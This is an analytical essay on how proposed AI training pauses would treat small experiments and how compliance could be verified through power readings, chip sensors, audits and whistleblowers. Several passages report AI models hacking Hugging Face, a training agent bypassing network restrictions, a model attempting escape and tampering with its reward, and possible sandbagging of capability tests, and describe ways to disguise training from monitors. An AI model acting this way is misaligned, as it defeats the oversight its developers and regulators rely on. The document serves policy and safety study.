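Every rule for a pause affects small experiments, even if it doesn't mention them. One example is a sweep that trains a 40-million-parameter model at 20 learning rates, which takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in total, or three hours on one H100. A larger example is a ladder of four runs from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP, which a developer uses to predict the results of the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP run from the earlier example.

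### The six-month letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the laboratories wouldn't act quickly.

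The signatories wrote that they weren't asking for a pause on AI development in general. They wanted researchers to make existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret. The sweep and the ladder could both have continued, as could a trial run of almost any size, as long as the resulting model was no more powerful than GPT-4.

However, nobody can measure a model's power before training it. OpenAI hadn't published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, and outside estimates of around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP came later. A developer with better methods might have trained a more powerful model than GPT-4 with less computation, and learned only afterwards that it had broken the pause.

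A developer between two frontier runs could also have complied without changing its plans. In April 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, though it was doing other work that built on GPT-4. No major developer announced a pause in response to the letter, but OpenAI was already doing most of what the signatories asked of it, and its research went on as before.

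### The company pauses of 2026

The companies that stopped training in 2026 were trying to keep their models from breaking into other people's computers. They therefore chose which work to stop based on how dangerous it was to run, and paid little attention to how much it would help the next model.

After its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any job in which they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. This restriction was in addition to the two-week halt in reinforcement learning. OpenAI then reviewed the jobs individually and let some resume. On 18 August it had yet to move many jobs involving Astra, its next model, to more secure systems, and it was prioritizing safety and alignment work. Smaller-scale training continued, as did other research and work on customer products, according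 to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the halt as covering "certain frontier training". It gives no FLOP figure for smaller-scale work and doesn't mention sweeps or ablations. OpenAI was still holding back some small experimental runs after it had restarted the largest one, so size can't have been its only criterion. It probably kept training a ladder of new small models throughout the halt, because such models are too weak to attack anyone.

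A second pause followed in September, after an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and used it to question a public chatbot. OpenAI abandoned that run. In its incident report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the company said it was pausing all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its defences further.

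The wording leaves it unclear how much stopped. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, all training of the most capable models stopped. If it also applies to training, ordinary pre-training could have continued, because a model that is only predicting text doesn't use tools. OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had resumed "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference", which suggests, but doesn't prove, that pre-training had never stopped.

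On either reading, whether the September pause applied depended on the model rather than the size of the run. A half-hour experiment on OpenAI's best model would have had to stop if it used tools, while the sweep and the ladder could have continued because they train small models from scratch. This is almost the reverse of a computation threshold, and it hampered safety research, much of which needs the most capable models.

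OpenAI's later statements also concentrate on frontier models and how to contain them. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* again gave sandboxes (isolated computing environments) as the protection for models during research.

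Anthropic paused reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments over the summer and had resumed most of it by 31 August. An environment is a set of tasks, with tools for attempting them and a way of scoring the attempts. Anthropic announced no pause of pre-training or small experiments, so the sweep and the ladder could have continued there too.

An earlier measure at Anthropic shows how a pause can be used for preparation. In April 2026, the company froze all changes for about a month to the training environments it used in production, because staff were building new ones faster than its checks could vet them. It asked the people responsible for the environments to test and fix them during the freeze. Reviewers flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could collect by cheating. The freeze made later training safer and probably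 more effective, since a model learns little of use from a broken task.

Anthropic also moved some researchers from pre-training and reinforcement learning to security work that spring. That may have slowed its preparation more than its pauses did, because researchers doing security work aren't designing experiments. No rule for a pause restricts what researchers think about, but a company can leave them less time to plan experiments by assigning them other work.

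These pauses are flawed models for a common rule because each company decided what to stop, what counted as small or risky, and when to resume. A company could act within days and make sensible exceptions, but its rivals had no definition to hold it to.

### MIRI's two thresholds

MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and setting the limits too high could be catastrophic. The ban would start a little below the amount of computation used to train some existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, about 5 × 10²⁴.

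The treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the same two limits, and its Article IV sets out an approval procedure. A country reports each medium-sized run before it begins, hands over all the training code and gives officials supervised access to the data. Officials also approve in advance a set of small changes the developer may make during the run. If officials don't reply within 30 days, the developer can go ahead, though officials may extend the deadline repeatedly and the country may appeal. Officials can ask for copies of the model as it trains, and can halt a run, or a whole class of runs, if they see worrying abilities.

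Article IV also limits post-training runs to 10²³ FLOP, which partly closes the gap that reinforcement learning opens in a rule based on pre-training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 100,000 GPU-hours would come to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP if each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which would exceed the limit. Fine-tuning an existing model for half an hour would fall far below it, provided officials didn't count the computation used to pre-train the model.

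The November agreement's list of approved methods for medium-sized runs is meant partly to help enforce the ban on restricted research. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in a developer's code, Scher and colleagues would treat it as evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

The sweep is far too small to need approval. The ladder's first three runs don't need it either, and neither does the fourth if the developer stops it just short of 10²² FLOP. If the whole series uses known methods, the developer can ask permission to add runs at 10²³ and just under 10²⁴ FLOP. The 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP run would then be only about 36 times the size of the ladder's largest run, so the prediction would be better than the original ladder's. With a new method, the ladder has to stop just short of 10²² FLOP, and the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP run would be about 3,600 times the size of its largest run.

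The Muon optimizer shows how this would affect a new method. Moonshot's test of Muon with weight decay, at 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, would have been small enough not to need approval. Moonlight, at 10²³, would have needed approval and presumably failed to get it, because Muon wouldn't have been on the list. Kimi K2 would have been large enough to be banned. Moonshot could have known that weight decay fixed Muon in a model with 800 million parameters, but would have had to guess whether it did in much larger ones. The ban on research might have prevented even the first test if officials considered halving the computation a "dramatic" saving.

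### What 16 chips and 10,000 chips can do

Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft allows in one group outside monitored facilities, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates that chips train with 8-bit numbers and reach 50% of their top speed. An H100 would then perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is two and a half times the speed in the earlier examples. The calculation for 16 of them is:

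- 16 × 10¹⁵ = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole group
- 10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = 625,000 seconds, or about 7 days
- 10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = 62.5 million seconds, or about 2 years

At the slower speed, the times would be about 18 days and five years. At either speed, a group outside the monitored facilities would have to train for years to reach the forbidden size, which is good protection against a secret frontier run as long as methods don't improve much in the meantime.

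It is much weaker protection against research. In one year at the faster speed, the same 16 chips could perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, enough for roughly 4,000 tests of one-billion-parameter models at 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP each. A few people could use those tests to do a lot of work on optimizers or data mixtures, all within the limits on computation.

Large clusters widen the gap further. Ten thousand H100s can perform about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. That is enough for more than 2,500 runs just under 10²² FLOP, none of which would need approval. Together they would use about 26 times as much computation as the largest run the draft allows. The cluster would have to be in a monitored facility, so inspectors could learn of the training, but they would have no reason to stop it based on the size of the runs.

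A limit on each run therefore doesn't limit research. The draft counts a large hyperparameter search as one training run, but a developer could describe 2,500 runs as hundreds of separate projects. Enforcement would then depend entirely on the ban on restricted research, and officials would have to judge what each project was about.

A government could instead limit the total computation that an organisation spends on experiments. Under a limit of 10²³ FLOP a month, a company could make ten runs of 10²² FLOP or about 830 tests of one-billion-parameter models, but not both. It couldn't escape the limit by splitting its work into smaller runs, and officials wouldn't need to decide whether a new optimizer was dangerous. The sweep would take only 1/25,000 of the monthly allowance, so such a limit would restrict the number and size of experiments without stopping the smallest ones.

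### Shares of a company's computation

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals also limit the total to a share of each company's computation. They apply to American frontier companies, though the group would prefer an international agreement.

As a stopgap, the AI Futures Project would require companies to use all their computation to run finished models for outside customers. This is the only rule considered here that certainly stops both the sweep and the ladder. Companies could get around it by having an outside firm generate training data with their models and then buying the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid them to buy AI-generated data or to train on anything they keep from their work for customers.

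Since the stopgap applies only to frontier companies, a university or a start-up with its own chips could keep running sweeps and publishing the results. The stopgap would also leave companies with a large stock of chips that they could switch back to training in a day. The AI Futures Project worries about this mainly in international agreements, because they could last long enough for far more unused capacity to build up, and very rapid progress might follow if one suddenly collapsed.

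Under the longer-term proposal, 70% goes to customers and 25% to published safety research, which leaves 5% for capability experiments, frontier training and the AI agents that help with both.

A company with 100,000 H100s would have 5,000 available under the 5% share. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, those chips could complete the ladder in about an hour and a half, while the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP run would occupy all of them for 208 days. The rule therefore constrains large runs far more than the preparation for them, and a sensible company would respond by doing more of its research with small models. It would also have to limit its use of AI agents, because every chip running an agent would be unavailable for experiments, a trade-off that MIRI's thresholds don't impose.

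The AI Futures Project would have the government measure the capabilities of companies' models, including unreleased ones, and raise the minimum shares if progress was too fast. A company might train its models to do badly on the tests, but the group thinks auditors could probably detect this. Research progress that hasn't yet been used in a model is harder to deal with. A better optimizer that nobody has used in a large run doesn't affect any model's score, so a company could accumulate such methods for later while the measurements looked reassuring.

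### Publishing the results

Compulsory publication is meant to discourage companies from passing off capability research as safety research under the 25% share.

Suppose two rivals each plan a $500 million training run, and one spends $10 million on experiments that find a way to cut the cost by 10%. Only that company saves $50 million if it keeps the method secret. If it has to publish, both save $50 million, and it ends up $10 million behind its rival because it paid for the experiments. A company that mainly wants to stay ahead would do better to put its secret experiments in the 5% share and use the published share for real safety research.

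This removes the competitive motive to hide preparation, but some motive to prepare remains. In the example, the company that publishes is still $40 million better off than if it had done nothing. It also has to spend the 25% on something, so the $10 million isn't really an extra cost. And companies sometimes publish capability research voluntarily, as Moonshot did with its improvements to Muon. A regulator should expect some preparation in the published share, where it would at least be visible.

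The rule also needs a publication deadline that is long enough for researchers to finish and check their work, but too short for a company to use a discovery in its next model before publishing it. A one-year deadline might give a company enough of a lead to do that.

If safety researchers experiment on a company's newest model with its real training code, rivals can also learn from the published code how to build a similar model. Researchers who have to publish everything might therefore use older code and simpler models, and their results might not apply to the systems that matter. The AI Futures Project sees a direct trade-off in which stricter publication rules make cheating less attractive but also make the safety research less relevant.

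As a compromise, it suggests publishing all results by default, and all code apart from exceptions approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors for permission to withhold more. The auditors would have complete records of the work and would ensure that any progress on capabilities was made public. The minimum would start at around 5% of computation, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent it all on capabilities, and would rise towards 25% once the system was producing safety research. A company could also meet its minimum by donating computation to outside safety organisations.

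Anthropic's recent work illustrates what the auditors would have to decide. Anthropic deliberately trained a large, Opus-class model on 80 real environments in which a model could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its restricted environment and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. The finding is useful to every developer. But publishing all the code would include the 80 environments, which Anthropic built to train its products, and a rival could fix their faults and use them.

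Publishing research would also help foreign rivals. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by roughly four to eight months and thinks that much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. It therefore recommends publishing only safety research while the United States acts alone. Under an international agreement, it would favour publishing all AI research, including sweeps and ladders. It acknowledges that the case for secrecy depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the methods anyway. If they would, publication would mainly reduce American companies' advantages over one another.

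Publishing everything under an international agreement would stop any participant from gaining a private lead by preparing. But a secret project could still gain a lead by reading the results, and everyone's methods would improve. Publication is therefore better for preventing a race between companies than for protecting a pause from someone who intends to break it.

### Limits on the models that do the research

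None of the rules so far restricts which AI systems may design and run the experiments, although the shares limit how many a company can run. MIRI's draft concentrates on training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once an AI system can do much of AI development, governments would also need to control its use, which would require more intrusive measures.

Companies already rely on AI agents for research. According to OpenAI, its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth of computation a day on them.

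The AI Futures Project proposes barring companies from using a model to conduct or assist AI research until at least nine months after it finishes training. Engineers could still run the sweep and the ladder, alone or with an older model's help. The rule would slow research most when models were improving fastest, because a nine-month-old model would then be furthest behind the newest one. It would also delay the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage research or shape its successor's goals. Companies could sell a new model before they could use it for research, so the public would see its abilities earlier.

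The proposal fits badly with a pause because it would stop restricting anything nine months into the pause. By then, every model that companies had when the pause began would be old enough to use. A fixed limit on capability wouldn't expire. The AI Futures Project mentions that alternative but thinks a single country could sustain it only if the limit were fairly high.

Auditors would also have to decide what counts as assisting research. An agent that writes the code for a sweep clearly counts, but a new model that answers an engineer's question about statistics or checks a training run for signs of misbehaviour is a less clear case. OpenAI uses automated investigators for such checks and estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference computation being monitored. A strict age limit might force a company to supervise its newest model with an older, less capable one. The AI Futures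 Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to abuse.

### A limit on risk

The AI Futures Project regards all these measures as substitutes for limiting the chance of a catastrophe directly. In the long term, it would prefer a rule that has independent assessors estimate the risk from each company's operations and requires the company to keep that risk below a maximum. Its example of a maximum is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, which it admits is enormously high. Companies could then use any mix of experiments and precautions that kept them under the limit.

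Such a rule would favor small experiments, because a sweep creates almost no risk in the month it is run. The sweep adds to risk mainly later, when a better model exists or a rival has copied the method. The AI Futures Project concedes that short-term assessments have trouble accounting for such effects. It also expects companies to pressure the assessors, and fears that a government could use a rule based on judgment to punish companies it dislikes.

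### The rules compared

The table assumes that everyone obeys the rule. The sweep could continue under every rule except the one diverting all computation to customers, and possibly MIRI's ban on research.

| Rule | Preparation it stops | Safety research it keeps | What a verifier has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | None, unless a trial model would be more powerful than GPT-4 | Nearly all | Whether a planned model would be more powerful than GPT-4 |
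| OpenAI's August pause | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models | Smaller-scale training and evaluation | Nothing, since the company set its own terms |
| OpenAI's September pause | Tool-using work with its most capable models, and perhaps all their training | Work on weaker models and work that needs no tools | Nothing, since the company set its own terms |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Training in higher-risk environments | Most | Nothing, since the company set its own terms |
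| MIRI's thresholds, approved-methods list and research ban | Trials above 10²⁴ FLOP, new methods above 10²², and restricted research at any size | Small runs, and larger ones that win approval | Whether a method is new, and whether research advances toward superintelligence |
| All computation to outside customers | All experiments on the company's chips | Only work that needs none of the company's computation | Whether the customers are genuine and no data comes back |
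| 70% to customers, 25% to published safety research | Many large trials, but few small experiments | A large amount, if researchers can publish it | How the company divided its computation, and what it may withhold |
| Only models at least nine months old for AI research | None that people or older models can do | Most, if the rule exempts it | Whether a model's task counts as AI research |
| Limit on risk | Whatever would take a company over the limit | Most | The probability of a catastrophe |

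## What a verifier could observe

A verifier checking a pause needs to know whether chips are training a model and how large the run is. If the pause bans preparatory research too, the verifier also needs to know what each experiment is for. Hardware measurements provide good evidence of training, weaker evidence of size and almost none of purpose. To learn an experiment's purpose, inspectors have to read code and documents and talk to the people involved.

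The table shows the most that each kind of evidence could establish if nobody interfered with it.

| Evidence | Is training happening? | How large is the run? | What is it for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat and cooling equipment | No | Only how many chips the site could hold | No |
| Power at the site's meter | Usually, for one large run | Only roughly | No |
| Network traffic | Often | How many chips worked together | No |
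| Counters and sensors on chips | Usually | An upper limit, from chips and hours | No |
| Repeated runs of declared jobs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Code | Yes | The planned size | Whether the method is new |
| Experiment logs | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Research plans | Only what the company intends | The planned size | The stated purpose |
| Staff | Yes | Roughly | Often, if they know and are honest |

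### Outside the data centre

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s produce about 10 megawatts of it. Removing that heat takes rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which are visible from satellites and look out of place on the small building that would hold the chips. A verifier could use this equipment to estimate roughly how many chips a site could hold, but not to tell what they are doing.

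Electricity use is more informative. When many chips train one model together, they draw more power while calculating and less while exchanging results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that tracks this cycle even when its timing drifts. In tests on simulated data centre power readings, the software detected at least 96% of large training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases where the site was mainly serving customers. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

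Some operators would try to disguise their training. Kimpson and colleagues still detected 87% of runs within a day under the most effective disguise they tried. In a small experiment, that disguise also nearly doubled the computation needed to train a model to the same standard.

The method is much less useful for small experiments. On a single chip the rhythm is faint because the chip doesn't stop to exchange results with others. On one A100, the rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4%. The power draw of separate experiments also rises and falls at different times, so the changes partly cancel out at the site's meter. If the pause permits some training, the software may detect a permitted run. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the rhythm which run it belongs to or how large the run is.

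Total energy use is only a rough measure of how much computation took place, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. A small computation that uses a lot of energy per operation can produce the same power readings as a much larger one that uses less. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, conclude that power readings alone set only a loose limit on the amount of hidden computation. A verifier who can also re-run the declared work can set a much tighter limit.

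Inspectors could also record network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway device that would capture data entering and leaving a cluster, so that inspectors could later compare it with what the operator declared. The proposal doesn't cover how to judge whether the declared work is allowed, which is the difficult part of a ban on preparation.

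### Records from the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how countries use AI chips. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power. The others are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think countries could eventually use these methods to verify rules on large-scale AI, but that operators could probably get round the technical ones until researchers have developed them much further. They consider only uses of thousands of chips for several months, to avoid intruding on smaller work. Nearly all the experiments discussed so far fall outside that range.

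In 2026, several groups tested ways of recognising AI training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report, including temperature, power and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and trained a program to distinguish AI training from other work. The method protects trade secrets because it doesn't inspect the AI model or its data. But it depends on the chips' readings being accurate, which nobody can yet guarantee when the operator controls the software.

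An external sensor avoids that weakness. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip. Training was easiest to recognise by the optimizer's weight update at the end of each step, which doesn't happen when a model is answering customers.

Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used the same kind of probe, but fitted a program only to recordings of permitted work and had it flag anything that looked different. The program caught all 188 periods of training that Kimpson had hidden among customer work, usually within three seconds.

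| Test | Undisguised training detected | Worst result on disguised training | False alarms or errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, chip counters | 98.9% | 43% | 3.06% of other work flagged |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, current probe | 94–100%, depending on the model | 48%, or 98% with an extra rule | 3% of all work misclassified |
| Kimpson, current probe | 100% | 99.9% | 0.1–0.6% of permitted five-second readings flagged |
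| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated site meter | At least 96% | 87% over a day | 1% of five-minute readings flagged |

These rates aren't directly comparable, because each group used different disguises. The two current-probe studies also used a single chip, and the site-meter study used no real data centre. Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms at scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would set off about 27,000 false alarms a day, although one alarm is too few to establish the rate.

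Kimpson emphasises that an alarm from his monitor shows only that the work was undeclared, not that the chip was training or that anyone broke a rule. An alarm should start an inquiry, as an anomaly does in nuclear inspections. The verifier must also record every kind of permitted work in advance and supervise the recording. That may be practical at a site that serves a few models to customers, but at a research site, where engineers change their code every day, the monitor would probably raise alarms much of the time.

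If a pause permits small experiments, much of the training will be lawful, so a verifier needs to know how large each run is as well as recognise that it is training. The verifier can calculate an upper limit on a run's compute by multiplying the number of chips that worked together by their top speed and the time they ran. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s used in earlier examples, 1,000 linked H100s would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so a 30-day job on them can't have broken that threshold.

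*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests enforcing such a limit by restricting the connections between groups of chips. For instance, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. They could still answer customers in text, which takes little data, but couldn't efficiently join a training run spread over thousands of chips. On their own, 128 H100s would need about six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. But they could complete about 37 experiments a day with one-billion-parameter models, so the restriction would hardly affect preparation.

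Scher and Thiergart also describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and inspectors rerun some of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the inspectors accept the chip-hours for those jobs as explained. The operator must then show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

Large training runs are easier to rule out than small experiments. In 30 days, 20,000 H100s provide 14.4 million chip-hours, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million, so inspectors could rule one out even if almost half the hours were unexplained. But a one-billion-parameter experiment takes only 83 chip-hours, so to rule out a single undeclared one, inspectors would have to account for all but 83 of the 14.4 million hours.

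Even perfect accounting of compute would reveal little about a run's purpose. The size of a run limits what the finished model can do, but not what people can learn from the experiment or where they can use the result. A 40-million-parameter model may be useless as a product, but developers could still use it to choose the learning rate for a frontier run.

### Inside the company

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with restrictions on AI research. He groups them by target and orders the methods within each group by an informal judgment of their benefits and drawbacks.

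| Target | Number | Highest priority | Lowest priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Declared organisations that might do banned research | 12 | AI-assisted code review | Secured workplaces without personal devices |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training for new methods | Allowing chips to run only approved models |
| Spread of dangerous models and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Keeping today's algorithms and data secret |

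He left out the least promising ideas, so even the last in each group has some merit. Five of the 28 wouldn't normally count as verification but would give other countries more confidence.

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the most effective ways to find secret projects. For declared organisations, he favours automated review of code and of what AI systems are doing, and he thinks reviewing training for new methods is especially valuable. Governments could fairly easily introduce whistleblower programmes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements by employees, but many of the technical methods need a lot of development, especially those that check how chips are used.

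**AI-assisted code review.** An AI system would screen all of a declared organisation's code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents. It could report only findings relevant to the agreement, such as a new training algorithm, so human inspectors wouldn't need to read the rest. Companies already use similar tools to find bugs and security flaws.

A reviewer of this kind could recognise an unfamiliar optimizer much faster than a person could. But inspectors would have to make sure that the review happened every time and that the company ran the code it had submitted. Repeating some of the declared jobs would help. They would also need a reviewing system that was competent, hard to trick and not trying to sabotage the verification. Even then, the review might not show what an experiment was for, because the code for a learning-rate sweep is much the same whether the result will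 go into a phone model or a frontier model.

**Registration of research plans.** Besides preventing accidental violations, a registered plan would give officials something to compare with the code and logs. If a team registered ten runs and carried out 500, officials could ask about the discrepancy. American medical researchers already submit studies on people for advance review. Registration is weakest when a project changes direction for legitimate reasons, as research often does. Officials would have to allow revisions, and a company could use them to move gradually into banned work.

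**Resident auditors.** The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher proposes something similar for the AI organisations most able to do banned research. A resident auditor can ask why a team ran an experiment, and might notice that a supposed safety team presents all its results to the people planning the next large model. Software that checks one file at a time would miss this. But an auditor at an AI company would have a harder time recognising what was out of place than an inspector at a power plant, because researchers are supposed to try new things, while a plant does roughly the same thing every day.

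A cheaper alternative is to have companies keep meeting notes and records of code changes and chip use, and give them to inspectors on request. Scher thinks that companies would accept this more readily but that it would provide weaker evidence.

**Staff.** Staff can reveal plans that nobody wrote down. To encourage them to come forward, Scher suggests anonymous channels, financial rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to question staff at the sites they visit.

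Companies could also have five or more employees from different divisions sign regular statements that no banned research is under way. This costs little, but Scher expects it to be ineffective against a highly competent violator. He would consider using lie detectors to prompt further investigation, though he acknowledges that scientists haven't established their reliability. How well all these methods work depends on how many people know about a project and how loyal they are to it. An engineer who runs an ordinary sweep may have nothing to report, because nobody has told them how the result will be used.

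### Two hundred small runs

Suppose an auditor at a frontier company finds 200 small training runs, covering 40 learning rates at each of five model widths. The models range from 40 million to one billion parameters, and each was trained on one H100. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest runs used 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP each, and all 200 together used 6 × 10²¹.

The team might have been testing whether the best learning rate stays the same as models get wider, so that the company could use that rate for a frontier model. It might have been choosing settings for a one-billion-parameter phone model. Or it might have been a safety team investigating whether the learning rate affects how much a model memorises.

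An auditor probably couldn't distinguish these runs from the building's other power use on the site's meter. Sensors on the chips would show that about 200 of them had been training, for between eight minutes and three and a half days each. Network records would show that the chips weren't working together. The auditor could then be confident that these were separate small runs, each far below a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Even their total is below the 10²² FLOP at which MIRI's draft would require approval.

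To check that the company has described its 200 runs correctly, the auditor repeats 20 of them, chosen at random, and all 20 match the company's descriptions. Repeating them takes about 17 days on one chip, or up to three and a half days on 20 chips with one run each. If the company had misdescribed 20 of the 200 runs, the sample would have had an 89% chance of including at least one of those.

The code contains nothing new, only an ordinary Transformer, the AdamW optimizer, and the published rule for rescaling learning rates as models get wider. The rescaling rule suggests the team wanted settings that would carry over to a wider model, but the phone team would also have had good reason to use it, since most of its runs were smaller than the model it planned to release.

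The logs show that the same learning rate worked best at all five widths, which would be useful to anyone planning a frontier run. If the logs also contained a configuration file for a model 50 times as wide that used that learning rate, the auditor would have strong evidence of preparation for such a run. The absence of such a file is weak evidence against preparation, because an engineer can easily remember one number.

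The company registered the project as tuning for a phone model, and the runs match that plan. The engineer in charge confirms this in an interview. Then someone on the frontier team mentions that they intend to look at the results.

That remark is the auditor's best evidence of preparation, but it is inconclusive. The engineer may have been telling the truth, and the frontier team may never use the learning rate. The auditor knows almost everything about the 200 runs, but whether they help a later large run depends on a decision the company may not have made yet.

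### False alarms

Most experiments would be lawful, so even an accurate test for forbidden research could produce mainly false alarms. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose researchers in the monitored countries carry out 10,000 lawful experiments and 10 forbidden ones each month, and an automated review catches 95% of the forbidden ones.

| Lawful experiments wrongly flagged | False alarms a month | Forbidden experiments caught | Share of alarms that are correct |
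|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 300 | 9.5 | 3% |
| 1% | 100 | 9.5 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |

If each alarm took an inspector two days to investigate, the 3% rate would keep about 30 inspectors fully occupied, and all but about ten of their investigations each month would be of innocent people. After a few months, the inspectors might stop taking alarms seriously.

A 3% false-alarm rate is similar to what Rahman and Tajdari achieved, but they were separating training from other work, which is much easier. Nobody has published a comparable error rate for recognising the purpose of an experiment. Measuring one would be hard because researchers would first need a large collection of experiments whose purposes they knew for certain.

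A second, independent test with the same error rates would reduce the 300 false alarms to nine, while still catching nine of the ten forbidden experiments. Real tests are unlikely to be this independent. For example, a program that reads code and one that reads research plans would probably both flag a student's honest work on a new optimizer.

Inspectors would do better to combine automated review with information from people. Suppose a whistleblower identifies a team in which 10 of 100 experiments are forbidden. The review that flags 3% of lawful work would produce 9.5 correct alarms and fewer than three false ones, because inspectors would be applying the same test where violations are much more common.

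AI agents would make it harder to check every experiment. In the earlier example, 20,000 H100s could run 360,000 small tests in 52 days, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 360 false alarms.

### AI systems that do research

If AI agents design the experiments, inspectors can monitor the agents as well as the training runs. Scher suggests using classifiers to check what people ask AI systems to do, which tools the systems use and what they produce. An agent often writes out a plan before it starts a training run, so its records might contain a reason for each experiment that a human engineer would not have written down. The stated reason may be wrong or incomplete, but checking these records is one of the few ways to collect evidence of an experiment's purpose on a large scale.

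Many companies already use such classifiers to detect prohibited uses of their models. Scher thinks companies could fairly easily add AI research to the prohibited uses, but would find it much harder to prove to outside inspectors that the monitoring covered everything. People or models might also disguise the research. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, inspectors could be confident only if they monitored nearly all the clusters capable of running one.

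Officials could also restrict chips to running models they have approved. To approve a model, they would need to know that it couldn't do banned research, but current tests can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Chips would also need a trustworthy way to identify the model they were running.

Governments could instead try to prevent companies from building such models. Scher's example is a rule that limits code to 5% of a model's training data and requires the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Such a rule would do little about models that already exist.

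Scher notes that monitoring AI agents raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people, so inspectors might be able to read everything a research agent writes, though they couldn't do the same with an employee.

### Clusters nobody has declared

So far this section has assumed that the verifier knows where the chips are. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest part of verifying research restrictions, because many useful experiments fit on a handful of chips, as Barnett found, and no known method could reliably find every cluster that small.

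According to Koopmanschap and Barten, smaller sites are harder to detect. At 10,000 H100s, cooling equipment usually reveals a site. At 1,000, the site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. At 100, everything fits inside a 12-metre shipping container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units. In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

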